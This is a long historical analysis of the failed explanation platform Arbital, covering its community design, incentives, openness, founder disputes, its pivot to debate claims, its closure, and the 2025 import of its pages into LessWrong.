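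He used the term "community design" for what holds such a community together. Much of his early work on Czech Wikipedia was translating documents about norms and setting up ways to give feedback and resolve disputes. He wrote that editors want to help collect human knowledge, but that they keep going day to day because they work with other dedicated people and see others improve what they wrote. Good work also brings them standing, responsibility and some power, and senior Wikipedians have real influence because so many people read what they oversee. He saw almost no thought about this in Andreev's account, and noted that recruiting users is a separate matter.

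Andreev replied that Bruylant had done some work on community design, but agreed with the general criticism.

The documentation also partly counters Kulveit's argument. Arbital had ranked roles, a scale for rating pages and a procedure for disputes, and the regulars enjoyed each other's company. Its formal rules may well have been more elaborate than Wikipedia's at the same age. A commenter who had written for Wikipedia in its early days, mostly about video games, remembered much looser standards on neutrality and sources, and doubted that Wikipedia would have got far if everything had needed a citation from the start.

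Kulveit's experience was slightly different, because the Czech edition could borrow rules that English-speaking editors had already worked out. So Wikipedia's history fits better with the idea that an elaborate design keeps people than with the idea that one is needed to attract them.

Arbital couldn't offer the rewards on Kulveit's list just by writing guidelines. Contributors could see their pages improved only if other people were editing them, and the power to approve changes matters more on a site that millions of people consult than on one with 200 readers a day. Kulveit correctly identified what was missing, but most of it would have followed from having more readers and writers.

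### Incentives that nobody built

Yuan said that Arbital didn't seem to have a good story about incentives. Yudkowsky objected that he had designed a solution from the start, but that it "didn't get implemented in time". Two people asked him to describe it, but neither got an answer in the thread. Another commenter pointed out that the company had found time to switch to a different product, so time could not have been the whole problem.

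The company planned to add rewards for writers only after the team had solved explanations, but solving explanations required writers. That order would make sense if good writers were going to come anyway and the site only had to sort them. They didn't come, so the order was a poor one, and someone asked why the company had planned such important features for years later.

Points and votes can keep some people writing, as they have with Yuan on Math StackExchange. Wikipedia manages without a public score, although its editors have the informal standing that Kulveit described. Neither site is much of a guide to Yudkowsky's design, which nobody has described in detail. Votes also have to come from readers, so his design might have run into the same shortage of readers as the rest of Arbital.

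A commenter suggested paying for good explanations. Andreev answered that the company had considered this and decided it wouldn't scale, because each explanation took so many hours. The commenter replied that only the first wave would need payment. The company could ask possible writers what they wanted to read, pay for explanations of the most popular subjects, and use those pages to attract volunteers. A contest with a cash prize might do the same for a fixed sum.

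Arbital could have afforded to pay for explanations. At an illustrative rate of $50 an hour, a ten-hour explanation would cost $500 and a hundred would cost $50,000. The company raised $300,000 that August. Andreev was right that a wiki whose founders pay for every page can't grow very large and isn't self-sustaining. But the proposal was to pay for enough pages to find out whether others would follow, and he didn't explain why that would fail.

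The same commenter suggested a cheaper option, a barter system. For example, a game theorist who wanted to learn complex analysis could write pages in exchange for someone else's pages on that subject. Andreev was skeptical because he knew of no such system that had worked.

### Was the site closed?

Several people on LessWrong thought Arbital's failure had a simple explanation. One described it as an unpromoted, invite-only platform that had failed because too few people contributed, and asked whether anyone had thought of this. Andreev asked, "How is it invite only?"

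The company had said so earlier, in Arbital's appeal to investors. The rules seem to have changed after that, and the apparent contradiction arises partly because the statements date from different times and partly because they use "invite-only" in different senses.

| Source | Who could contribute |
|---|---|
| Arbital's appeal to investors, undated | Selected invitees could comment and edit |
| Andreev's list of features, as revised in August 2016 | Anyone could propose edits to mathematics pages |
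| *What’s up with Arbital?*, 2017 | Anyone could open an account and start a blog, but strangers' comments needed the blog owner's approval |

Andreev was right about 2017, though his critics had been right earlier, and many of them had not noticed the change. One believed that the site had never left its closed test. Another had asked how to help and was told about a waiting list. A third had tried and failed to make an account, and Andreev told them that this now worked.

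In 2017, Arbital still showed visitors a "Propose comment" button where most sites have an empty comment box. Andreev explained that the team had worried about trolls, somewhat prematurely. Pages could take up to 30 seconds to load, and one person who tried the site saw a blank screen for about ten seconds. A commenter who had worked on Citizendium, a failed rival to Wikipedia, thought the main thing Arbital lacked was the openness of Wikipedia and StackOverflow. When a team member shared an Arbital post on Facebook, this commenter replied there because it was easier.

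Arbital's lack of openness explains the difference from Wikipedia better than the other explanations do, since anyone could edit Wikipedia from the beginning. But most of the people Arbital invited, including Yuan, didn't write for it. If the most promising explainers weren't interested, random visitors probably wouldn't have been either.

The Arbital team could not tell in advance who the promising contributors were. One commenter suggested that Wikipedia depends on a fairly small number of people with unusual motives, and nobody could have identified and invited those people in 2001. They found the site and started editing. Good explainers who already had blogs or a reputation on StackExchange were the easiest for Arbital to identify, but they also had the least need for another place to write. An open site would have let others identify themselves, though it would still have needed many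 more visitors and a page they could easily improve.

Andreev conceded that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, though he couldn't say exactly when. It had more than once discussed opening the site to more people and had put it off, sometimes because the site wasn't ready. He thought the larger problem was that the team had never decided what it wanted people to do there.

A small exchange under his 2017 post supports him. A reader wrote that they "could be persuaded to start (slowly)" on pages about set theory and analysis. Andreev answered that he wasn't into persuading people, but that the reader should go ahead if they wanted to write. The reader forgot about it for a while, then came back and asked how to see which pages already existed without clicking through the whole site. Andreev sent a link to the list of mathematics pages and warned that it would take a long time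 to load. Another visitor who tried it saw a blank page.

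## How the company chose what to build, turned to debate and closed

In three years Arbital went from explaining alignment to explaining mathematics, then to hosting debates, and finally to working on a blogging site that never opened. The main source for these decisions is Andreev's postmortem. Rogstad, Zolayvar and Yudkowsky reviewed it, so it is unlikely to contain large mistakes about what happened. But it is one founder's recollection, and the others might have explained the decisions differently.

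### Building to Yudkowsky's design

In January 2015 Andreev was tired of looking for a startup idea and went back to the one he had turned down. He still had doubts but thought that at worst he would build a tool that only Yudkowsky found useful. Yudkowsky supplied the design and Andreev wrote the code, expecting to have something to show possible users within a few months.

The date kept slipping as Andreev understood more of the design. Yudkowsky asked for a lot of features and had good reasons for most of them, but neither man was very good at deciding which to build first. Andreev guessed that better choices would have made the work about 25 percent faster. He built a question-and-answer system but could hardly test it because nobody was there to ask questions. He also built a feature that gave a group its own private Arbital at its own address.

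Later in 2015 Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document explaining what Arbital was, how it differed from other sites and why it was necessary. A running joke within the project was that Arbital would solve every other problem too. Yudkowsky had first called the project Zanaduu, a pun on "doomed" and Xanadu, the system of linked documents that Ted Nelson began designing in 1960 and spent decades trying to finish.

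Andreev later considered the project in light of the startup investor Paul Graham's advice that a company may begin by building for just one user. Andreev thought this worked only if that user relied heavily on the product and resembled later users. Yudkowsky met neither condition, since he never used some of the features he had requested and very few people write explanations as long and complex as his. The nearest group Andreev could think of was college textbook writers. Building for Yudkowsky alone would have been fine for a private tool, but Andreev wanted a company with a mass audience and had no idea who its first hundred users would be.

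### The argument about early users

Around April 2015 Andreev showed some people what he had so far, though he spent most of the demonstration explaining the idea. They found it interesting, but perhaps not for them. He worried that he was building without knowing what users wanted, so he wanted to release something small quickly and learn from its users. Yudkowsky thought people could not give useful opinions on a product until they had seen and used it.

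Yudkowsky (2017), *Blind Empiricism*, a chapter of the book *Inadequate Equilibria*, retells this argument, with the details disguised, as a conversation with an unnamed startup founder. Andreev has said that he was the founder. Yudkowsky warned that his version was unfair to the people he had talked to.

The founder wants to put a primitive version of a web application in front of users as fast as possible. Yudkowsky predicts that they won't want it. The founder answers that no plan survives contact with reality, but admits to being disheartened because one group has already turned down an early version. Yudkowsky says that a "minimum viable product", the startup term for the first version worth releasing, has to be "the best tool in the world for some particular task or workflow". Nobody has a reason to switch to anything less, so the founder learned nothing from the refusal.

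Yudkowsky complained that the founder had stopped trying to predict what users would do, and without a prediction there is nothing for a test to contradict. He did not object to testing itself. He thought a good use for an early version was to predict which parts a friend would find difficult, then have the friend try it and see whether the prediction was right. He also distinguished the few core features that make a product the best at something from the decorative ones that founders add hoping users will like them.

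Andreev's case for early release is also strong. A designer can be badly wrong about other people, and the longer he works without them, the more he builds on the mistake. A commenter on the chapter said early release helps prevent errors such as overconfidence about how users think and growing attachment to announced plans. Another commenter pointed out that the two positions are closer than they look. In *The Lean Startup*, which did much to popularize early release, Eric Ries tells founders to list the assumptions their company depends on and then build something to test each one.

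Both men turned out to be partly right. People were lukewarm about Arbital in 2015 and enthusiastic about the mathematics site in 2016, but few of the enthusiasts wrote anything. So Yudkowsky was right that people's opinions of an unfinished product are a poor guide. But Andreev could have learned more by asking them to write one page than he did from their opinions.

Andreev concluded that he should have drawn every screen in detail, printed the drawings and shown them to people, including Yudkowsky. He guessed this would have taken a month or two. He never did it, partly because the first version always seemed to be a month or two away. The drawings would have made the idea much easier to explain, but they could not have shown whether anyone would write for the site.

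### The MIRI test, the money and the break with Yudkowsky

A few weeks before the first release, a designer named Greg Schwartz went over all the screens with Andreev and often pushed him to drop features. Andreev later thought Schwartz had some of the specifics wrong but had noticed a deep problem: the site had too many features, and people didn't use a lot of them.

The company opened the site to MIRI as a private test at the end of 2015, but the researchers were slow to start using it. Andreev later regretted not moving the Agent Foundations forum, where people already discussed MIRI's kind of research, onto Arbital. That would have brought in real users at once, but a forum belonged to the debate stage of the plan, and the company was still working on explanations.

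In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors. Most of them invested because of Yudkowsky, and a few knew Andreev personally. The company planned to attract a great many users first and then look for something to charge for. A commenter with startup experience complained that the postmortem hardly mentioned money. Andreev replied that they had definitely planned to make a lot of it, but there were too many steps between what they were building and any income.

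Around the same time, the three programmers decided that things were not going well, mainly because they relied on Yudkowsky to choose each feature and say how it should work. He wasn't in the office every day, so they often had to wait for him. They couldn't work ahead because they couldn't predict what he would want next. When they tried to do something their own way, he frequently overruled them. Andreev wrote that Yudkowsky always had a decent reason, but that in many cases the programmers had a point too.

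Yudkowsky was officially only an adviser, but a reader of the postmortem asked whether advisers commonly have so much control over a startup and was told that they don't.

From then on Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar made the decisions and occasionally asked Yudkowsky for his opinion. This was awkward, since most of the investors had put in money because of him. But Andreev could no longer explain parts of his own company's strategy, and he sometimes disagreed with them. He concluded that whoever runs a project should never do anything that doesn't make sense to them. But he still thought in 2018 that Arbital's many features were a large part of what made it good. He remembered complicated features that seemed obvious once they suddenly "clicked".

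### Claims

The team spent about a month deciding to drop mathematics and choosing what to do next. By mid-November 2016 it had settled on debate, the second of its five problems, and begun to redesign the site around claims, pages that each state a proposition and let readers vote on it.

Andreev's description of the site's features gives an example of each of the two types of vote. Readers would give a probability for "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer". They would mark how strongly they agreed with "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin", which is advice and so can't be true or false in the same way. Everybody could see how the votes were spread and could hover over a cluster to see who had cast them.

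The company expected people to blog on Arbital and make a page for each claim they discussed. Other bloggers could then use the same claim in their own posts. If ten people wrote about vitamin D, they would all link to one page, which would hold the votes and the discussion.

If ten readers vote on the vitamin D claim, five at 10 percent and five at 90 percent, the average is 50 percent, which is nobody's opinion. But the two clusters show at a glance that the readers disagree and who is on each side, which is usually less clear from a long comment thread. The disagreement may not be real, though, if one group was thinking of people who lack vitamin D and the other of people in general.

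This happened often enough that users made a claim page about it, *Arbital claims are significantly more useful when they are fairly well-specified*. Its writer tried to follow the claim's advice by adding a note that "significantly" meant at least 30 percent more valuable to people sharing models. Somebody replied that the 30 percent didn't make much sense to them. The writer agreed that it hadn't gone very well, and said the page was partly a test and that removing the ambiguity had been harder than expected. Another user objected to a claim containing the word "many" because it could have meant 5, 50 or 500.

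One reader had hoped for a tree of arguments, rebuttals and counter-rebuttals. Andreev replied that the team had ruled this out almost from the start because such trees are hard to read and take a lot of work to maintain. Claims take much less work, but their votes show only how many people believe something, not why. The team considered adding comments that would help two people find the point their disagreement depended on, but never built them.

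Predictions worked best as claims. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made 105 predictions for 2017, and Arbital's *ssc predicts 2017* listed 57 of them for readers to vote on. According to the page, voters would get an email at the end of the year telling them how they had done. "Bitcoin will end 2017 higher than $1000" was easy to score, since anyone could look up the price on the last day of the year. Some of the others, such as the prediction that Libya would remain a mess, were harder. Alexander also predicted that an attempt to revive LessWrong would seem less successful by the end of the year.

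Andreev called this page one of his favorite things from the period. But it worked partly because Alexander had already written the predictions, and most of them would prove true or false by a set date. Claims about how to build a safe AI had no such date, and somebody would have had to write each one.

### A single place for discussion

On 27 November 2016, shortly after Arbital changed course, Anna Salamon published a post that seemed to describe exactly what the company wanted to build. Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. She also advised Arbital and had helped the team plan the change.

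Salamon (2016), in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, argued that the world was in serious danger and that people around LessWrong had a real chance of helping, particularly with AI. To do so they had to build on each other's thinking, which required a single shared conversation. When five of them met, each should be able to assume that the others had read the same important posts. If somebody published an argument and ignored the evidence against it, others should notice and object. LessWrong had once worked like this, she wrote, but since its decline people had been publishing good work in many places, and none had replaced it.

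In December Arbital put itself forward as a replacement for LessWrong. It had three full-time programmers, a wiki that could keep the settled parts of a discussion, and enough money for at least a year. Andreev's best guess was that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official successor. The finished site would combine the features of Reddit, Wikipedia and StackExchange with the core of Facebook.

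For the time being, however, people had to apply, and the company planned to admit them a few at a time to a trial community called Arbital Labs. Others could ask to write their own pages, but the company did not guarantee that these would appear in the Labs feed. Limiting admission was a reasonable precaution, since LessWrong's users were already complaining that newcomers had lowered the quality of discussion there. But it conflicted with Salamon's purpose, because a group can't have its main conversation in a place that most of its members are still waiting to join.

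Salamon's post also started an effort to repair LessWrong. She said that she and others planned to post there more often, and several commenters proposed putting one trusted user in full charge of the site. One commenter thought it was a really bad idea for Andreev to hint that Arbital was "working on something", because this would draw away people who wanted to help LessWrong in exchange for a vague promise of something nice later. The people Arbital most needed could therefore put their effort into LessWrong instead, which already had their old posts.

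### Why the debate site stalled

Yudkowsky had often been absent, and once he stopped running the product, nobody was in charge of it. The three programmers had to agree on what to build and how, so they discussed even small details, and their work slowed considerably. It took them a while to fix this. In *What's up with Arbital?* Andreev added that they had also disagreed about the best approach.

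The team tried harder than before to find out what users wanted. They interviewed people, drew the screens before building them, and talked to bloggers in the rationalist community around LessWrong, who were mildly supportive. They approached only a few potential users because they didn't yet know what form the debates should take.

According to Andreev, people reacted much as they had to the mathematics site. They loved the idea, but they imagined that someone else would do the writing and that they would read some of it and perhaps leave a comment. He said he was the same. Claims did nothing to solve this problem, because bloggers who used them had to word the claims and link to them in addition to their usual work. Andreev pointed out that anyone with 15 minutes to spare for this could spend them on Facebook instead.

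He nevertheless thought that claims had been "moderately successful". He gave no figures, and the team abandoned claims after a few months, so it's hard to know how they would have developed. Readers seem to have found voting easy enough, but the site had more trouble getting bloggers to supply claims to vote on.

### The departures and Arbital 2.0

At the beginning of 2017, Andreev burned out. He apologized to the team and spent a month playing video games. When he came back, he no longer believed in the debate site, because he had decided that most rationalists would not put serious work into improving online debate. He was upset that so few had gone out of their way to help, but he admitted that he was the same way and couldn't blame them.

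Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to carry on. Andreev wanted to stop asking people to do new things and instead build a better tool for blogging, which they already did. The three considered running both projects at once. After discussions that Salamon helped mediate, Rogstad and Zolayvar left and Andreev went on alone.

Andreev called his new project Arbital 2.0, and later summed it up as "Tumblr for mathematicians". Each user would have several channels, one for each interest, and readers would follow only the channels they liked. He could write about AI in one, scuba diving in another and the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in a third. He would begin with mathematicians because he thought no good blogging software handled mathematical notation well. Once enough people had joined, he would return to the five problems in their original order.

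Some readers of his 2017 notice were unconvinced. One thought that reusing the name borrowed goodwill from a more ambitious and altruistic project. Others pointed to the blogging company Medium, which had recently laid off about a third of its staff, and doubted that a site could first seek a mass audience and then turn it toward the truth. After the postmortem, a commenter mentioned that Google+, the social network Google closed to the public in 2019, already had something like channels, called Collections. The commenter added that the few people they knew who still used Google+ were nearly all mathematicians.

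Andreev had better evidence of demand this time. He wrote to more than 100 mathematics bloggers he didn't know, and a good number replied enthusiastically. He had learned to distrust enthusiasm, but these people were already writing, and he was only asking them to move their blogs. Around the summer of 2017, he often could not make himself work, although he still believed in the plan. He gave up at the end of the year with the software about 70 percent written, so he never learned whether the bloggers would have moved.

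In January 2018 Andreev was closing the company and handing all of its software to MIRI. This was no surprise, since Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages on the old site in 2017 and relied on its features, and Andreev had predicted that MIRI would probably take over the software if the company failed. Several people, including one investor, wanted the code released for anyone to use, and Andreev thought it likely would be. He had come to think that software mattered less than he had once supposed, and that the main shortage was of good pages and people who would read them.

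### Did anybody test the design?

Readers of the postmortem disagreed about what the failure meant. One group thought the company could have learned early and cheaply that its main assumption was wrong. A commenter wrote that every version of Arbital depended on many people creating content, and that each time the company looked at what users did, it paid a lot for evidence that they wouldn't. The commenter with startup experience listed several assumptions and how to test them. The last column below shows what the company found through its own approach.

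| Assumption | Cheap test | What the company found |
|---|---|---|
| People will write for free | Ask them to write before building the site | Most of those it invited wrote little or nothing |
| The format helps readers | Make a plain website with the reading features and no editing, about a week's work | Readers loved the Bayes guide, but nobody could tell why |
| Readers will want more | Put up one guide and ask for newsletter sign-ups | Andreev reported no such test |

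The other group thought that nobody had tried Yudkowsky's design. One commenter adapted a remark of G. K. Chesterton's about Christianity, and wrote that people had found Arbital difficult and left it untried. Andreev accepted that there was a good case for this. He estimated that the company had built perhaps 15 percent of what the 55-page document described, and said that it had followed Yudkowsky's directions for only a year and a half. (The company had claimed about 20 percent for its first version. Both figures are rough, and the intended features may have multiplied in the meantime.)

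The failure of the unfinished site is weak evidence on this question, and the method from the Bayes guide shows why. Take somebody who thinks it equally likely that the full design would have worked and that it would not. Yudkowsky says that he never expected the versions the team built to attract many users. So even if the full design was good, an unfinished version had, say, a 95 percent chance of failing. If the design was bad, the chance was perhaps 99 percent. Then the odds that the design was good go from 1 : 1 to

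(1 : 1) × (95 : 99) = (95 : 99)

which is a probability of about 49 percent. The two groups expected nearly the same result, so it can't do much to decide between them.

The writers' behavior is better evidence, because writing an explanation takes about as much effort on a finished site as on an unfinished one. If able people won't write even one page when asked, more features for readers probably won't help. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that his design included rewards for writers, which the company never built. But if those rewards would not have worked, most of the missing 85 percent doesn't matter much.

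The company could have tested the rewards without building the rest of the site. It could have asked forty capable explainers to write a page each and offered half of them the rewards in Yudkowsky's design, with a staff member doing the software's work by hand. If both halves had written equally little, the design would have lost its best defense. If the rewarded half had written much more, and kept writing after the novelty wore off, the critics would have had to admit that the company had tested the wrong thing. Under Yudkowsky's own rule in *Blind Empiricism*, both sides would have had to record their predictions first, so that neither could explain the result away.

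The experiment needs a description of the rewards, and Yudkowsky had not published one when the company closed. One commenter suggested releasing the team's design notes or recording him explaining the idea to someone. Andreev doubted this would be enough. He thought it would take about 200 pages to describe only what the team had already built in enough detail for others to copy it. Someone who joined Arbital during Andreev's break reported that people who had several long conversations with Yudkowsky still proposed ideas he considered very bad.

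This should make people more doubtful about the design. If Yudkowsky alone could judge whether a version followed it, he could blame any failure on a departure from it, and no failure would count against the design. Andreev expected him to say that a site built to anyone else's specification would work less well or not at all.

The full design would also have taken too long to build. If a year and a half of work produced 15 percent of it, the whole would have taken about ten years at the same pace. A larger team might have been faster, but the company had raised enough for roughly one year with three programmers, and later investors would have wanted to see users long before the tenth year. The critics have the better case about how the company should have spent its money. They have not shown that Yudkowsky's rewards would have failed, and nobody could show that while the 55 pages remained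 private.

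## From a failing site to LessWrong: the scrape, the mirrors and the 2025 import

The Arbital site stayed online after the company closed, but there was little sign that anybody was maintaining it. Andreev's description of the site, which he had last revised in August 2016, still said that it was a beta version and that the team would continue working hard to improve it.

Pages loaded slowly even while the company was running, and by 2019 emmab found the site "unusably slow". By February 2025, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

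Logging in probably stopped working some time after September 2019. On 23 September, Anton Chaynikov proposed two changes to Andreev's description, and the site recorded them under his account. They are the first entries in that page's log since March 2017. Andreev's 2016 text is still the current version in emmab's copy of the page, so apparently nobody had approved the changes.

The Bayes guide also broke, at least for some readers. Under *Bayes' rule guide*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter recommended a video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown to people whose link failed after they selected a path on Arbital. Selecting a path was supposed to adapt the guide to the reader.

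Writers had trouble getting their own work back. Patrick Stevens, who wrote many of the pages on abstract algebra, asked for a copy of the site's data about a year before emmab made one. He remembered being told that this was "Too Difficult". The company was closing at around that time, so an export tool for volunteers can't have been a high priority. But emmab later made the copy from outside, apparently without the company's help.

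### emmab's copy

A scrape is a copy of a website made by a program that opens each page and saves it. People could download emmab's scrape and read it on their own computers. It also contains the record behind each page, which includes the full text, the names of the people who liked it and a log of changes. The record for Andreev's description, for example, lists 25 likes, eight editors and 2,591 views. Without these records, it would be much harder today to find out who wrote what on Arbital.

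The first version of the copy lacked Yudkowsky's dialogue introducing Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that uses unlimited computing power to predict any sequence of data. The dialogue's address suggests that it was a tab on another page, which may be why the program missed it. The commenter who noticed the gap also got an error at the original address, so for a time readers could not find the dialogue on Arbital or in the copy. Another commenter reminded emmab that it was still missing, and by 28 June 2019 a new version of the copy included it.

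emmab's second version also repaired the links between pages and the display of mathematics.

The response on LessWrong was friendly and a little puzzled. One commenter found a lot of good material they hadn't known about, and another asked what Arbital was. A third thought the project supported their view that Arbital's elaborate features had never added more than about 30 percent to the value of the writing, but they didn't explain how they reached that figure. People were glad to have the text even though the copy had lost most of the features, which is some evidence for this view. The evidence would be stronger if they had been comparing the copy with a working Arbital rather than a site that hardly loaded.

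### Why the license mattered

A wiki's writers normally own the copyright in what they write, so anyone who republishes the whole wiki needs permission from all of them or a license that covers every page. Some of Arbital's writers had long since left. Bruylant had added a page about the site's content license in July 2016, during the drive for mathematics pages.

emmab at first kept the scraping code off GitHub, where programmers publish their code, and only included it in the file that people could download. The reason was the load on Arbital, because everyone who ran the code might have downloaded the whole struggling site again. emmab added a line to prevent this and asked people not to remove it without good reason. When a commenter asked for a license for the code, emmab chose two very permissive ones, MIT and the Unlicense.

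That settled the licensing of the code, but the package also contained Arbital's pages, which emmab had no right to license. emmab put the code on GitHub only "now that I know arbital's license", which evidently allowed people to republish the pages. Without that license, a careful volunteer might have kept the copy private, and the writers' work would have depended on a server that nobody was looking after.

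### The mirrors

Other people soon put the copy online, first at obormot.net. The copying was indiscriminate, so Arbital's index of liked pages lists both a page titled "Mid Term", with the teaser "Such great mid-term", and Yudkowsky's page on building a machine that makes as much diamond as possible.

GreaterWrong added Arbital to the two forums it already displayed, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its stated focus is speed and usability, which Arbital badly needed. Its version of Arbital's *AI alignment* page shows the pages below it as a tree, so readers can still see how Yudkowsky arranged the subject.

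Someone who seems to have worked on the later import was grateful to have this mirror to link to, but pointed out that it lacked a large share of Arbital's features, such as working claims and a menu for choosing between lenses. A mirror could also do little for writers, since changing a copy doesn't change the original. The mirrors preserved Arbital's pages, but for several years people could only read them.

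### The import

On 20 February 2025 LessWrong's team announced that it had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong instead of trying to keep the old site running.

The team had to rebuild part of LessWrong first. It redesigned the wiki pages and the Concepts page, which lists them, and released the new page design a few weeks early to find bugs and "to see how many people complained". Most Arbital pages explain an idea rather than label a group of posts, so the team also let users create wiki pages that aren't tags.

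It then had to decide which of Arbital's features were worth the work.

| Arbital feature | On LessWrong after the import | Can authors use it on new pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Readers switch between tabs, and can link to a particular one | Yes |
| Summaries | Authors can write several for one page, and the pop-up shows each under its own title | Yes |
| Likes | Readers like pages and lenses under their own names | Yes |
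| Red links | Authors link to a page that doesn't exist yet | Yes |
| Claims | The team revived a similar LessWrong feature for predictions | Yes |
| Paths and guides | Readers can follow the old ones | No |
| Requisites | Readers can see the old ones | No |
| Page speeds | Readers can see the old labels | No |
| Relationships between pages | Readers can see the old ones | No |
| Marks, page grades and review by domain | The announcement doesn't mention them | Apparently not |

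Claims were easy to justify because LessWrong had once had a nearly identical feature. Its earlier predictions ran through Ought, a research organization. When Ought shut down that service, the LessWrong team kept the old predictions as a read-only record.

The features in the upper half of the table help people read and judge a single page. Paths and requisites were supposed to connect pages by many writers. On LessWrong, a new explanation of conditional probability can't be added to a path in the Bayes guide. The team kept the old paths to preserve the structure of the imported material, and gave no other reason for not allowing additions. It was probably right to save the effort, given how much trouble requisites had caused Arbital's programmers.

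The team also promised to redirect old arbital.com links to the matching pages on LessWrong. It wanted Yudkowsky's approval first, which might require substantial changes to the new features, and it hoped to finish within a few weeks. Nobody reported in the comments under the announcement that this had happened. Without a redirect, old links in blog posts still depend on the old server, because the mirrors have different addresses.

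### How likes decide what people see

LessWrong's users could already vote on individual changes to a wiki page, which was meant to reward good editing. The team conceded that this "didn't quite work out" and wouldn't have shown readers which pages were good. A like on a page or lens now counts as much as the user's strong vote on a post, but it adds nothing to any author's karma. It does move the page up the Concepts list, which ranks each page by its best-liked version. If a page has a score of 30 and one of its lenses has 50, it ranks above a page with 40.

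One commenter saw a problem with this. The tag "Rationality Quotes" had 136 posts but no likes, so readers had to click many times to find it. The commenter suggested ranking pages by a formula that would count both:

(karma + 10) × (tagged posts + 10)

"Rationality Quotes" would score 10 × 146 = 1,460, above an imported page with 100 karma and no tagged posts, which would score 110 × 10 = 1,100. The person who replied said that a page's place should depend on whether people think it deserves attention, and that anyone who disagreed could like "Rationality Quotes". This helped Arbital's pages, most of which arrived without tagged posts. It also made the early ranking depend on very few people, since much of the karma came from Ben Pace and the person who replied, who had gone through the pages together.

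### Who may edit, and the case for lenses

The announcement invited edits, particularly to stubs, red links and incomplete pages. It set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to strong pages, especially those in a single author's voice, but did not specify who would decide which pages qualified or what an edit had to achieve.

The policy is easy to defend, because Yudkowsky's pages depend on running jokes and carefully worded definitions, and a dozen well-meant corrections could easily make one of them worse. But it steers newcomers away from the pages they are most likely to have read and toward the stubs, which are often the pages nobody found interesting enough to finish. A reader who thinks of a better example for "Mild optimization" can't tell whether it is good enough to add, because nobody has described the standard.

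Lenses were supposed to solve this. A commenter asked what they were for, and got an answer that begins with what the writer considered the central problem of any wiki, which edits to accept. The argument went roughly like this:

1. An expert reads a Wikipedia article on their own subject and thinks they could write a much better one.
2. Doing so takes a lot of work, and whoever wrote the present version is attached to it and will probably argue for undoing the change.
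3. If the expert can add a lens, the old version stays as it was and nobody has to fight over it.
4. Readers like the versions they prefer, and the software sorts the lenses by likes.
5. If the new lens is better, it can eventually replace the original.

The writer added that wikis tend to read as if a committee had written them, and that lenses leave room for an individual author. Lenses would answer Yuan's objection to fitting his explanations around other people's. A researcher who rejects Yudkowsky's account of a problem could also say so in her own words on the same page.

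The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people open a page in a year and one in five of them also clicks on a new lens. If readers like the two versions equally often, the original collects likes five times as fast. To catch up, the new lens has to be liked by its readers more than five times as often as the original. Any new lens has this handicap as long as most people read only the version that opens first. A writer with followers can get around it by linking straight to the lens, and on a page with hardly any likes, a few approving regulars would be enough. The scheme was meant to help unknown writers with better explanations, but they are less likely to have that support.

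In a footnote, the writer raises a bigger difficulty by saying that all this applies "after you have solved the problem of 'does anyone care about this wiki?'". Arbital also had lenses, but it never solved that problem.

Other commenters argued about the word "lens". One took it to mean one person's opinionated view of a topic, as in a concept "seen through EY's lens" (EY is Yudkowsky). Another said this was wrong, and that lenses were versions for different readers, such as programmers or the general public. Arbital had used lenses that way, but the LessWrong team had introduced them as "Opinionated tabs!", which was closer to the first commenter's reading. LessWrong had kept the feature's name and appearance but somewhat changed its purpose. Several people preferred "version", "variant" or "perspective", and one person who wanted to make a lens had to ask what to click on.

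### What an editor would have missed

The first request in the comments was for a prominent list of recent changes. The commenter wrote that if the team wanted a community of editors, the list would be "their home", where they could follow and encourage each other's work. Kulveit had said much the same about Czech Wikipedia. The replies addressed the commenter's other suggestions but not this one.

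Someone else wanted a list of the pages that a given user had contributed to. LessWrong showed every edit separately, so thirty small changes to one page filled the screen. The reply was that no such list existed yet, but that it was an obvious thing to want. Writers get no karma from likes on a wiki page, so the list would have been one of the few ways to show what they had done.

A third reader wanted to dispute part of "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals", the page with Yudkowsky's reply to critics of the Orthogonality Thesis. When they clicked the comment button, a box for questions and proposed changes to the "wikitag" replaced the article, so they asked whether there was a good way to comment on the article itself. The person who replied agreed that the wording focused too much on proposing changes, but defended making comments less prominent on wiki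 pages than on posts because many comments go out of date. That is reasonable for a page on a settled subject, but when a page argues one side of a dispute, the comments are where readers would find the other side.

A few willing contributors made all three requests in the first discussion of the import, and the team may have fulfilled some of the requests since. The team had put a lot of work into the reading experience, but these contributors wanted to know where the other editors were.

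### The reading list

Newcomers faced hundreds of imported pages in no particular order, so LessWrong's team chose about twenty that it found the most engaging and valuable. It paid test readers to review the selection, and used their comments and its own taste to order the pages. The resulting list has 38 entries in two groups of 19. The first group is about the size of the original selection, so the second was probably added later.

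The team described the order as "Top Hits", arranged so that a reader who starts at the top shouldn't miss any major prerequisite. For example, the entry on efficiency comes just before the comparison with corporations, which uses the concept. Arbital's software was meant to do the same job with requisites, but this list is the same for every reader, whatever they already know. A mathematician who starts at the top has to get through 19 entries before reaching "Uncountability".

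Paying test readers was a good idea on the part of LessWrong's team. Arbital could have benefited from doing the same, because it had too few readers to grade its pages properly. The team didn't publish how many test readers it paid or what they thought, so outsiders can't tell how much the readers changed the team's mind.

Yudkowsky and MIRI did not endorse the selection, as the team noted in a footnote, but many people will assume from its title, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, that Yudkowsky chose the articles himself. The introduction names Christiano among the people who wrote Arbital's good content, but the list includes none of the posts that Arbital's index credits to him. A newcomer who follows the list will learn Yudkowsky's side of their long disagreement and very little of Christiano's.

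The team also published the list as an ordinary post "to ensure visibility", evidently because a wiki page alone would have reached fewer people, even though the site had just spent months improving its wiki. The post drew 209 points. One reader called the pages a tremendous resource. Another member, explaining why they featured the post, wrote that the pages had made even familiar ideas such as corrigibility crisper, and that the concept of efficiency had been new to them.

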